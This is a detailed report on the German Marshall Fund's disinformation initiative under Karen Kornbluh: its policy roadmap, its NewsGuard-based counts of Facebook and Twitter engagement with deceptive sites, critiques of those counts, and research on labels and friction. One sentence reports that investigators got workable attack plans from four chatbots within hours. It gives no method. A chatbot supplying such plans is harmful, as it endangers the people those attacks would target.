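# The German Marshall Fund's Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative under Karen Kornbluh

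## The initiative, its director and its account of disinformation

The Digital Innovation and Democracy Initiative was a technology policy programme at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a non-profit think tank in Washington that works to strengthen cooperation between the United States and Europe. Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, built it up from October 2018. The initiative is known mainly for its counts of how often social media users engaged with deceptive news sites and for *Safeguarding Digital Democracy* (Kornbluh and Goodman, 2020), a plan for US policy published that March and subtitled a "roadmap". Kornbluh wrote the plan with Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, with contributions from Eli Weiner, a research assistant at the Fund.

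The roadmap deals with disinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive, and with platforms, the large services that distribute other people's content, mainly Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Twitter (now X). Its central claim is that a democracy can act against disinformation without making either the government or the companies the judge of what is true.

### Kornbluh and the programme

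Kornbluh began as an economic forecaster and went into government under President Clinton. According to her biography at the German Marshall Fund, she negotiated early internet policies at the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and was deputy chief of staff at the Treasury. She was later policy director to Senator Barack Obama. As President Obama's ambassador to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, she led work on the first global principles for internet policymaking. Before joining the Fund she was an executive at Nielsen, the data company, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

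Kornbluh's years at the regulator probably influenced the roadmap most. It bases its case on duties that apply to US broadcasters but not to platforms, such as naming the sponsor of a political advertisement and keeping a public file of who paid for it. Kornbluh had also worked on the arrangement she was now revising, in which officials of her generation let internet companies settle many problems by negotiating with civil society groups. Kornbluh and Goodman write that this arrangement worked well for some years and then failed once a few companies controlled the flow of news.

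The German Marshall Fund's *Former OECD Ambassador Karen Kornbluh to Initiate GMF Technology Policy Program* gave her starting date as 31 October 2018. The programme's brief covered jobs, frontier technologies, cybersecurity and a common transatlantic line on technology, as well as online disinformation. The programme had its full name by its public launch on 27 February 2019, where the main guest was Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner (2019) said that he did not want to regulate the platforms "into oblivion" but that they were doing far too little. His own ideas included disclosure rules for online political advertising and better access to data for researchers, both of which appeared in the roadmap a year later.

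Julie Fernandes, a civil rights lawyer who had served in the Obama Justice Department, joined the initiative as a non-resident fellow (German Marshall Fund, *Launch of The Digital Innovation & Democracy Initiative*). In April 2020 the German Marshall Fund (2020) announced the appointments of Sam duPont, a former US trade negotiator, as deputy director, and of Ian Wallace, who had run a cybersecurity programme at the think tank New America. By then it also called the initiative "GMF Digital" or "DIDI".

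On 31 August 2020 the initiative turned the roadmap into a year-long campaign, the "Digital New Deal". The German Marshall Fund (2020) promised action plans in five areas: dampening disinformation, strengthening trustworthy information, holding platforms accountable, universal access to broadband, and international cooperation. The first three repeat the roadmap's headings. Broadband was an addition that does not itself favour trustworthy information, since a faster connection carries good and bad information alike, but it was relevant in a year when the pandemic had moved school and work online.

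### After the Fund

Kornbluh was still director in early 2023, when *The Foreign Policy of Technology Event* (2023) advertised her as a speaker alongside Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace. Her last title at the Fund was Distinguished Fellow for Technology and Competitiveness. The Fund's biography gives neither a date nor a reason for her departure. She later served in the White House as principal deputy US chief technology officer and director of the National AI Office, and led the implementation of President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. She held that post until January 2025. Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs now lists her as an adjunct professor, a visiting fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology and a senior adviser at the Milken Institute.

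The Fund has continued to work on technology policy. Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Partners with German Marshall Fund and Stiftung Mercator* (2025) announced support for the next phase of the Fund's Transatlantic Tech Exchange, which brings together American and European policymakers and innovators to discuss data and AI. The exchange is close to the initiative's original brief, though it may be a separate venture rather than a successor.

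Kornbluh's subject is now AI, and her position has hardened. In September 2025, she and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for leaving out human rights (Givens and Kornbluh 2025, *AI must not ignore human rights*). In the full text, carried by the Gulf Times, they argue that standards already exist in UN principles and OECD guidelines, and that companies such as Coca-Cola and Volkswagen apply them or accept independent oversight under them. Most AI companies behave as if these standards did not cover them. The proposed remedy is largely for governments and companies to commit to the existing rules.

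Fourteen months later she wanted legislation. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, opened a newsletter called the AI Accountability Project with an attack on "tech exceptionalism", her name for the habit of claiming to be a new kind of thing so that old rules do not apply. Uber said it did not employ drivers, Airbnb that it was not a hotel, the platforms that they were not publishers. This is the roadmap's complaint about platforms, carried over to AI. On 30 November Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, declared the experiment in self-regulation finished. She asks for:

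- specific duties in statute, with default rules that take effect if a regulator misses its deadline;
- proof of safety from the developer, which independent testers would verify;
- an expert agency with its own source of funds;
- liability for harm, and enforcement by citizens and state attorneys general.

She puts so much into the statute because the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, so a vague mandate to a regulator is less effective than it used to be. In 2020 the roadmap proposed to "update" light-touch regulation, but in 2026 Kornbluh quotes with approval Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, who says "We can't just go with a light touch".

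Her evidence is mostly a series of recent failures. In one, government investigators got workable attack plans from four leading chatbots in under 12 hours each. Such failures are evidence against voluntary safeguards, but much weaker evidence that a new agency would do better. For that, she relies on comparisons with medicines, banks and nuclear power.

### How the roadmap explains disinformation

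Kornbluh and Goodman divide what reaches a reader into signal and noise. Signal is news from people who verify what they print and correct their mistakes. Noise is the material that disinformation campaigns add. On their account, a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone of a particular lie, because enough noise wears down trust in news generally. Even true material can be noise if someone has arranged for a person to see it repeatedly from what look like separate sources.

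Platforms make this easier in two ways. Printed newspapers gave readers clues to a story's reliability, such as a masthead, a byline and a separate page for opinion. A social media feed removes most of these clues and shows every story in much the same format. The software that ranks the feed also favors whatever holds users' attention, because the companies sell that attention to advertisers.

The law gave platforms little reason to change. Section 230, a 1996 provision of US communications law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post and lets them moderate those posts. A newspaper can be sued for libel over a letter it prints, but a platform that carries the same words generally cannot.

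The roadmap describes how a false story spreads, using the example of a report that names the wrong person as a mass shooter. A hyper-partisan site publishes the name. Organised accounts share it, and the ranking software treats their activity as real interest and shows the story to more people. An influencer tweets it. The story spreads across platforms until it becomes a trending topic, and then mainstream outlets report it. People who come across it at that stage see a trend or a news report and cannot easily trace it to the site that planted it.

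That sequence is an illustration, not a documented case. In the roadmap's closest documented example, a French satirical site described the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the granddaughter of the financier George Soros, with a doctored photograph. Facebook users shared the article 14,503 times, and it lost its satire label as it spread and became central to a conspiracy theory about the two. Nobody needed to plant the story, which suggests that the design of the feed causes some of the damage that the roadmap attributes to campaigns.

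Kornbluh and Goodman sort the methods under five headings. The first is Trojan horse outlets, sites that look like independent journalism but hide their agenda and skip journalistic practices such as bylines and corrections. These sites benefit from the decline of independent journalism. More than 1,800 local print outlets had closed in the United States since 2004, and a study cited in the roadmap found at least 450 partisan sites posing as local news, filled largely with software-generated articles. Russian military intelligence similarly used "alternative news" sites to plant stories for other sites to republish.

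Microtargeted political advertisements go only to people whose data mark them as receptive. In the roadmap's best example, Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group then run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., paid Facebook less than $200 for an advertisement about attention deficit disorder that led to its own website. The advertisement appeared 9,000 to 10,000 times, and every viewer the figures describe was a woman between 25 and 44. Few people outside the target audience see such advertisements, so few can contradict them, and the sponsor's name may conceal the donor. The roadmap forecasts total spending for 2020 of over $1 billion in one place and over $1.6 billion in another.

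Paid advertising was the lesser part of the Russian effort in 2016. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, bought about 3,400 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, while unpaid posts from Russian-linked accounts helped to reach 126 million people on Facebook alone. The third heading is therefore coordinated amplification. Bots and hired commenters do some of this, and commercial firms sell it cheaply, but sincere volunteers do it too. Supporters of Donald Trump organised "Trumptrains", lists of accounts whose members agreed to follow and repost one another. Twitter suspended 70 accounts that posted in favour of Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign, which was paying people to tweet. As the roadmap acknowledges, it is hard to write a rule that catches accounts like the pro-Bloomberg ones, spares the Trumptrains and still allows ordinary campaigning.

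Fake grassroots ("astroturf") groups imitate a movement. The Internet Research Agency ran a page called "Blacktivist" that drew 11.2 million engagements, and more than 62,000 users committed to attend events that Russian trolls organised. Kornbluh and Goodman worried most about private groups and encrypted messaging, whose content outsiders cannot see.

The fifth heading, inconsistent moderation, covers a weakness that the practices under the other four exploit. When the activist group Judicial Watch made a false claim about voter fraud in Iowa during the 2020 caucuses, Facebook carried a correction but Twitter did not, so the claim could keep circulating from Twitter. Outsiders also cannot check how a company applies its rules. According to the roadmap, nobody can demand from a platform after an election the equivalent of the flight recorder that investigators recover after an air crash.

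### Whether it changes beliefs or votes

Kornbluh and Goodman concede in the roadmap that traditional media were still more important than social media in the political debate of 2016. They take the point from *Network Propaganda* (2018), by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts, who also found that right-wing outlets in particular repeated stories that suited their side, whereas the rest of the press mostly kept to journalistic norms. Kornbluh and Goodman reply that stories which start online often end up in traditional media, and that platforms were becoming primary news sources. Both replies are fair, but if coverage by established outlets gives a false story its reach, then editors and television producers help spread it, and the roadmap proposes little about what they choose to repeat.

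The roadmap's evidence that disinformation influences people is of mixed quality. Psychologists have known since 1977 that repetition makes a false statement seem truer, sometimes even to people who know it is false. Experiments with thousands of participants found that repeated exposure also makes people more willing to share falsehoods. The roadmap also cites an anecdotal press report that some Facebook moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing. None of this evidence measures effects on voting, and the large reach figures count people who might have seen the content.

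Later research has mostly found small effects on politics. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (2023), by Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues, compared US Twitter users' survey answers with the Russian posts in their feeds in 2016. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

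In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues report an experiment in which randomly chosen users left one of the two platforms for six weeks before the vote. Polarisation, turnout and belief in the election's legitimacy barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced belief in some online misinformation, and perhaps votes for Trump, but the effect on votes did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

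These results make it hard to believe that online disinformation swings many votes in a single campaign. They are weaker evidence against the roadmap's broader claim that noise slowly corrupts the whole supply of news. A person who quits Facebook for six weeks still has friends who use it and still reads newspapers that follow it, so such an experiment cannot detect a change that affects everybody at once. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. The roadmap cites misleading advertisements about HIV prevention drugs, after which LGBT organisations reported that many of the people most at risk had gone without the medication. This is testimony from campaigners, not a measured effect, but an election study would not have detected the harm even if it was real.

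## Deceptive news sites and how engagement with them was counted

Kornbluh and Goodman had made a small start on measuring the audience of trojan horse outlets in the roadmap. In March 2020, eight of the ten most popular sites that repeatedly published false content were running disinformation about the coronavirus. That October, using a count that went back to 2016, the initiative found that Facebook users were engaging with links from deceptive sites more than three times as often as before the 2016 presidential election. The German Marshall Fund's *New Study by Digital New Deal Finds Engagement with Deceptive Outlets Higher* announced the result, and quarterly updates followed into 2021.

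### The method

The initiative relied on NewsGuard for all its site ratings. NewsGuard is a New York company whose journalists score news sites for reliability, and it sells the scores to readers and businesses. It applies nine criteria. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none, and a perfect score is 100.

| NewsGuard criterion in 2020 | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
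| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Regularly corrects or clarifies errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site with a total score below 60 received a red rating. The initiative classified sites by the two most heavily weighted criteria instead of by their totals. It called the 396 sites that failed the first criterion False Content Producers. Another 325 passed the first but failed the second, and it called these Manipulators. For comparison, it used 46 "trustworthy" outlets that passed all nine criteria. Every site was based in the United States, though some, such as Sputnik's, had foreign owners.

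The initiative counted a site that failed only the second criterion as deceptive, although such a site scores 100 − 18 = 82 with NewsGuard, 22 points above the pass mark. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, labels a score of 82 "Generally Credible".

The initiative counted sites that distort the news as well as sites that publish false claims, because Facebook's fact-checkers look for claims they can prove false and mostly miss distortion that stops short of outright falsehood. Laura Schwartz-Henderson, a fellow at the Fund, complained in NewsGuard's *German Marshall Fund*, a short account of the partnership, that the policy debate lumps false and misleading content together. The initiative's own headline figure also combines the two.

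The interaction counts came from NewsWhip, a company that tracks engagement on social media. For each site, NewsWhip added up the likes, comments and shares on Facebook posts that linked to it. *These were the top publishers on Facebook in August 2021* (Nicholson, 2021) explains that NewsWhip's monthly publisher rankings leave out videos that publishers upload directly to Facebook. The initiative's figures also exclude posts from private profiles, so they cover only part of the activity on Facebook.

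### The results for 2020

Between the third quarter of 2016 and the third quarter of 2020, interactions with False Content Producers rose by 102 per cent. Interactions with Manipulators rose by 293 per cent, from about 390 million to 1.52 billion. Interactions with both groups together rose by 242 per cent. Most of that increase came from a few sites, ten of which, all Manipulators, drew 62 per cent of the interactions. The initiative concluded that Facebook could cut disinformation dramatically by slowing the spread of a handful of sites.

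Kornbluh told Axios, in *Engagement with untrustworthy Facebook content doubles since 2016*, that she had instead expected the worst sites to decline while the merely misleading ones grew. Some of the coverage misreported the figures. The Quint's *Facebook Users Engaging With Misinformation More Than in 2016* gave them as growth in the number of articles published, probably because one sentence in the Fund's announcement reads that way.

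Much of the growth came in 2020. The initiative reported a 177 per cent increase that year, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Axios' *Scoop* later cited the same project's count of 941 million interactions with deceptive sites in the last quarter of 2019. The October figures imply about 1.8 billion for the third quarter of 2020, slightly less than double.

The next report, the German Marshall Fund's *Social Media Engagement with Deceptive Sites Reached Record Highs in 2020*, came out in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. Deceptive sites drew 1.2 billion of the 5.1 billion Facebook interactions with US sites in the fourth quarter of 2020. Over the whole year they drew 6.4 billion, twice as many as in any earlier year.

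The report added Twitter, where the initiative counted shares by verified (blue-tick) accounts. Of these accounts' 155 million shares of links to US sites in the quarter, 47 million were of links to deceptive sites, up from 28 million a year earlier. Verified accounts shared links to The Gateway Pundit, a False Content Producer, 7.2 million times and links to *The Washington Post* 6.3 million times. Of the 100 most successful articles from deceptive sites on Twitter, 62 included false claims of voter fraud.

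### Growth compared with other sites

The January report also gave the growth in Facebook interactions with all US sites in NewsWhip's database, a figure missing from the October announcement. The database holds about 200,000 US sites, including shops and company pages as well as news. Interactions with them grew by 75 per cent between the third quarter of 2016 and the fourth quarter of 2020. Over the same period, interactions with Manipulators grew by 165 per cent and those with False Content Producers by 21 per cent.

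To see how each group did relative to the rest, divide its growth by the general growth:

- Manipulators: 2.65 ÷ 1.75 = 1.51, a relative gain of about half.
- False Content Producers: 1.21 ÷ 1.75 = 0.69, a relative loss of about 31 per cent.

Manipulators' share of all interactions rose from roughly 13 per cent to 20 per cent, while False Content Producers' share fell from just under 5 per cent to just over 3. Together, deceptive sites more than doubled their interactions, but their share rose by only about 30 per cent.

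The absolute numbers are the better guide to harm, since a false cure is no less dangerous when other traffic has also grown. Testing whether Facebook had come to favour deceptive sites requires the relative figures, which by the end of 2020 supported that claim only for Manipulators. Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group that also used NewsWhip's data, found a similar pattern. Engagement surged in spring and summer 2020 at both *The New York Times* and partisan sites, but it grew disproportionately at the Daily Wire, a conservative site on the initiative's list of Manipulators.

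### The fall in 2021 and the end of the series

Engagement then dropped. Changes in Facebook interactions since the third quarter of 2016 were as follows.

| | Q3 2020 | Q4 2020 | Q2 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Content Producers | +102% | +21% | −72% |
| Manipulators | +293% | +165% | +59% |
| All US sites | not given | +75% | roughly unchanged |

The German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with Deceptive Sites on Facebook and Twitter Dropped* reported that verified accounts on Twitter shared 60 per cent fewer links to deceptive sites in the first quarter of 2021 than in the previous quarter. Facebook interactions with these sites fell by 15 per cent. Kornbluh said in The Hill's *Engagement with disinformation on Twitter, Facebook dropped in 2021* that the decrease showed the platforms had effective tools against disinformation.

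This is plausible for Twitter. The company had suspended Donald Trump and other accounts that drove much of the sharing, and deceptive sites fell from 30 to 15 per cent of all verified shares. But shares of The Gateway Pundit had begun to fall before Twitter suspended its editor, perhaps because interest in the election was fading. The case is weaker for Facebook, because interactions with all US sites fell by about as much as interactions with deceptive ones. Trump's suspension did have some effect there, since his page had linked to Breitbart 64 times in the last quarter of 2020 and those posts brought in 11 per cent of Breitbart's interactions.

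The German Marshall Fund's *Engagement with False Content Producers Plummeted on Twitter and Facebook* covered the second quarter of 2021. Manipulators accounted for over a fifth of Facebook interactions with US sites, their highest share in five years, while the share for False Content Producers had fallen to 1 per cent. Manipulators' share rose even though their interactions fell by 35 per cent in three months, because interactions with all US sites fell by 38 per cent. Interactions with a sample of 106 trustworthy sites fell by 56 per cent.

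This August 2021 report appears to be the fourth and last. The initiative had promised quarterly updates but seems to have stopped without an announcement. The series covers Facebook and Twitter before the 2022 midterms and before Twitter became X.

### Which sites the definition catches

The initiative described both groups as sites that masquerade as journalism, which is its idea of a trojan horse. Fox News, which drew more interactions than any other site in the October study, does not fit that description. It discloses its ownership and financing, corrects errors and labels its advertising. NewsGuard failed it for irresponsible presentation, and the initiative gave serious examples. Fox had published a claim that the drug hydroxychloroquine protects against the coronavirus, and had superimposed a man with a rifle on an image of protests in Seattle. These examples show bad journalism,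 but not that Fox hides its identity. An ABC News report on Good Morning America's website was more careful, describing Manipulators as sites that do not necessarily pose as news outlets.

In the last quarter of 2020, Fox News alone drew about 212 million interactions, a fifth of the total for all Manipulators. TMZ, the celebrity gossip site, was also on the list, with 29 million. The Western Journal came off the list on 18 March 2021, when NewsGuard reversed its earlier judgment and decided that the site presented information responsibly. Two months earlier, the initiative had used one of the site's articles as an example of a Manipulator's success.

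Because the method classifies whole sites, it also counts their accurate articles. One of the most popular pieces about vaccines in the second quarter of 2021, with 207,000 interactions, was a Fox Business report that Florida's governor had signed an order banning "vaccine passports". The German Marshall Fund conceded that such articles contained no falsehoods about vaccines, but objected that the sites' selection of coverage gave vaccine sceptics more room than experts or safety data. "Deceptive" is a strong word for that, though it is a reasonable complaint about an outlet's coverage over a year.

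The count excludes satire because NewsGuard labels satirical sites but does not score them. The study covered only US sites, so it would have missed the French site behind the Greta Thunberg rumour anyway. Excluding satire makes sense, since a site that calls itself satire is not hiding anything, but a method that sorts sites cannot follow a story like the Thunberg rumour from one place to another.

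Networks of fake local newspapers, filled mostly with machine-generated articles, fit the definition best. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had identified over 1,200 such sites, which belonged to five organisations with ties to one businessman. About 150 of them made up nearly half of the Manipulator group, but the German Marshall Fund found that they had little effect on the totals because very few people on Facebook responded to them. Most of the engagement the initiative counted came from large, openly partisan publishers rather than the kind of site its theory was about.

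Language models can now write such articles, and NewsGuard has adapted its rules. A site may fail the "responsible" criterion if it publishes AI-generated content without disclosure and without enough oversight to prevent egregious errors. The first criterion, which covered false content, now also covers "egregiously misleading" content. Some sites that the initiative would have called Manipulators in 2020 might therefore count as False Content Producers today, so anyone extending the old series would have to redraw its categories.

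### Objections to the count

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the October study by telling Axios that engagement does not capture what most users experience, and that it was misleading to judge the company's progress by it. His objection was reasonable, because a post can draw a thousand angry comments from a small audience while millions of people see another post without responding. Manipulators publish argumentative material that invites a response, so their share of interactions probably overstates their share of what people see.

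The initiative accepted part of this. In January 2021 the German Marshall Fund wrote that interactions do not always track how widely content is seen, because a platform can limit its visibility, but that no better measure was available. Facebook had the view counts. During 2021 it began to publish quarterly lists of the most viewed domains, links, Pages and posts in the United States; Stepanov (2021) introduced the second of them in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2021*. The Markup's *Facebook Isn’t Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) points out that different measures of popularity give different pictures of what the platform favours. A list of one quarter's most viewed items cannot show how the audience of more than 700 sites had changed since 2016, which was the initiative's question.

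A less obvious weakness is that the initiative applied NewsGuard's September 2020 ratings to every year back to 2016. It had little choice, since NewsGuard's work began only in 2018, and using a fixed list ensures that growth doesn't come from adding sites. But the list leaves out any site that spread falsehoods in 2016 and had closed or reformed by 2020, which makes the 2016 total too low and overstates the growth since then. Sites that were sound in 2016 and deteriorated later have the opposite effect, because they count as deceptive throughout. According to a summary of *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring and colleagues, 2025), a site's score changes about every 570 days on average. That amounts to two or three changes per site over four years, though many of them would not move a site into or out of the initiative's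 groups.

The University of Michigan's Iffy Quotient peaked in 2017, not 2020, which seemed to contradict the study. The quotient is the percentage of each day's 5,000 most popular articles that come from sites scoring below 60 with NewsGuard. The German Marshall Fund replied that the two measure different things. The Iffy Quotient is a proportion, so it does not rise when good and bad sites grow at the same rate. It also leaves out sites that score 60 or more, which include some of the Manipulators.

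Both points are correct, and the January figures support them. Adjusted for the general growth in traffic, engagement with False Content Producers had fallen since 2016, broadly as the Michigan measure would suggest. The large increase since 2016 depends on counting total engagement and including the Manipulators.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

The engagement counts depend entirely on NewsGuard's judgement, and since late 2024 senior US officials have accused the company of political bias. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, called it part of a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued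 it over low ratings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

Right-leaning American sites score lower on NewsGuard's ratings. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* quotes the researcher Lühring, who attributes this to small partisan sites that lack the editorial practices and transparency NewsGuard scores. The sites missing from NewsGuard's database did not lean systematically to either side. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2023) found that NewsGuard's ratings largely agree with those of other raters. This is good evidence that the scores are not one company's whim, but weaker evidence that they are neutral, since the raters could share the same outlook.

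A constant bias in NewsGuard's ratings could not by itself produce a rise in engagement, because the list of sites stayed the same from 2016 to 2020. But the top five sites in each group were conservative, and if NewsGuard had been too harsh on conservative outlets, some of the growth in "deceptive" engagement would have been growth in the audience for conservative media. The initiative pointed out that both groups included left-leaning and apolitical sites. Separate growth figures for those sites would have helped to answer the charge of bias, but the initiative did not publish them in its reports.

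On 20 May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its ratings, methods and customers. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explained that the commission was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists to keep advertising away from certain publishers. Such a boycott could break competition law even if every rating were fair, so the investigation does not test whether the ratings are biased. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with demands outstanding. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reported that NewsGuard put its share of the market for such advertising tools at less than 0.1 per cent.

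When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merged in 2025, the FTC also imposed a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued on 6 February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. In April the FTC withdrew its demand for records because it had reached a settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on what it called materially identical terms. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm.

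The two sides disagree about how much the investigation has harmed NewsGuard. Ferguson wrote that the company had not claimed any change in what it published, but its lawyer told the court that it had stopped reporting on misinformation in domestic advertising and now reported only on the foreign kind. The lawyer also put the expense of complying at over 30 per cent of total revenue. The company's petition had given a much smaller sum, more than 28 per cent of its revenue from advertising services alone. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case in October 2026. The judges again pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

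## Proposals on design, political advertising and public funding for news

The roadmap's proposals cover how feeds look and work, who may buy political advertising and on what terms, and who pays for reliable news. They address the conditions in which people come across material from the large partisan publishers that drew most of the engagement in the initiative's counts. The roadmap does not suggest shutting those publishers down, which a government that respects free speech cannot do.

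### Light patterns, labels and friction

A dark pattern is an interface that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. Kornbluh and Goodman give the example of a cookie notice that asks visitors to accept and offers no alternative except "learn more". Social media has a similar bias, since sharing a planted story is much quicker than checking it. As a remedy, they propose "light patterns", which make information and real options easy to find and use.

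Part of this is labelling, which they compare to nutrition labels on food:

- **News.** To appear as news in a feed, an outlet would have to disclose who funds and controls it and follow journalistic standards. An expert credibility rating would appear beside it.
- **Altered media.** Users would learn whether someone had changed a video or audio recording.
- **Algorithms.** Platforms would disclose how they rank, recommend and target content.
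- **Accounts.** Platforms would verify account holders, who could still post anonymously on services without a real-name policy. Bots would then be easier to find and remove.

Another part is friction, Goodman's term for features that slow sharing down to give people time to tell signal from noise. The German Marshall Fund's *U.S. Information Ecosystem Woefully Unprepared Amidst Coronavirus and 2020 Election Disinformation* (2020), the press release that launched the roadmap, likened it to social distancing. The roadmap would also reverse several defaults, so that platforms could not let third parties monitor, test or target users, or infer their political views, unless users chose otherwise. Feeds would be chronological or based on interests the user had picked.

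The companies would have to build all this under a code of conduct backed by a regulator. They have a commercial reason to resist, because slower sharing and plainer feeds probably mean less activity to sell to advertisers. The main attraction of friction is that nobody has to decide what is true, but this also means it slows corrections as much as lies.

### What Facebook and Twitter changed in November 2020

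Platforms tried several of these ideas around the 2020 presidential election. Facebook changed its ranking to boost mainstream news outlets and adjusted its interface to slow the spread of election content. Twitter prompted users to read an article before sharing it and to add a comment when retweeting (a "quote tweet").

Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23 per cent and quote tweets rose by 26 per cent, and that the two together fell by 20 per cent. If R is the original number of retweets and Q the original number of quote tweets, then −0.23R + 0.26Q = −0.20(R + Q), so Q is about 0.065R. Quote tweets, in which users add a comment, had therefore been only about 6 per cent of sharing, and their increase offset only a small part of the fall in retweets.

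The German Marshall Fund wrote that the platforms' changes "may have reduced" the spread of deceptive content. It found that Facebook interactions with the 106 outlets it counted as trustworthy peaked in the weeks after the election, while the boost was in force. On Twitter, verified accounts suddenly shared more articles from False Content Producers when the company withdrew some of its measures on 11 November.

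The caution was justified because the losing candidate was disputing the result in those weeks, which gave people unusual reasons both to read the news and to share claims of fraud. The Twitter evidence has a further problem, which is that the quote-tweet prompt stayed until 16 December, so its removal cannot explain the jump. That week the company withdrew a pause on recommending tweets from accounts people did not follow, and a rule that trending topics must carry an explanation. Twitter had found that the pause made no statistically significant difference to misinformation. Facebook interactions with Newsmax, a False Content Producer, rose from 1.3 million in the third quarter to 15.4 million in the fourth.

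Facebook changed too much at once for outsiders to separate the effects. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 temporary emergency changes to the news feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists at least three on 5 November. Bagchi and colleagues found, using Facebook's own data on views, that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. This is better evidence than the initiative had, because it measures what people saw. It is still a before-and-after comparison, and the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each did.

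Facebook reversed its emergency changes, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth. Twitter dropped the quote-tweet prompt because 45 per cent of the additional quote tweets contained only one word.

### Controlled tests of labels and prompts

Kornbluh and Goodman cited a study in which expert ratings beside a story had the strongest effect on whether people believed false content. Aslett, Guess and colleagues later tested credibility labels in a field experiment, described in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). They paid randomly chosen Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a coloured shield next to links in search results and social feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After about three weeks, they detected no average change in the quality of the news people read, and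 the labels did not reduce belief in false claims about the coronavirus or Black Lives Matter.

Part of the explanation is that more than 65 per cent of those tracked had visited no unreliable sites beforehand, so they had little to improve. Among the tenth with the worst news diets, the people it is most important for labels to reach, the average reliability score rose by 5.4 per cent during the experiment and 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after it. The researchers had not planned that analysis and call it suggestive.

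The choice of label also matters. In this experiment Fox News had a green shield, which marks a reliable source, but a few months later the initiative listed it as the largest Manipulator in its own count. A platform that adopted NewsGuard's overall rating, as the roadmap suggests, would have recommended the site the initiative thought most needed a warning.

Labels on particular claims work better, at least in surveys. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study of over 14,000 Americans led by Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins. Fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28 per cent and willingness to share them by about 25 per cent. But someone has to check each claim before it can be labelled, and in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would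 replace its outside fact-checkers with notes written by users.

Reminding people to think about accuracy does not require a fact-checker. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two large randomised trials of advertisements that gave such reminders. The Facebook trial, run by a team at Meta, covered 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the proportion who did so again in the hour after the first reminder fell by 2.6 per cent. In absolute terms, that was 0.057 percentage points, or one fewer sharer for about every 1,750 people reminded. Over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three reminders, there was no detectable effect. On Twitter, where users saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days, the fall was between 3.7 and 6.3 per cent.

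These effects are small, but the reminders were cheap and easy to ignore. On Facebook they also had no significant effect on other posts, whereas Twitter's quote-tweet prompt reduced sharing of every kind. Twitter's prompt to read articles before sharing them looked more effective. Digital Trends reported that people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing it, but that figure came from the company's own test, which measured reading rather than the quality of the articles. A computer model from the University of Copenhagen (2025) likewise suggests that friction reduces sharing but does not by itself raise the quality of what people share.

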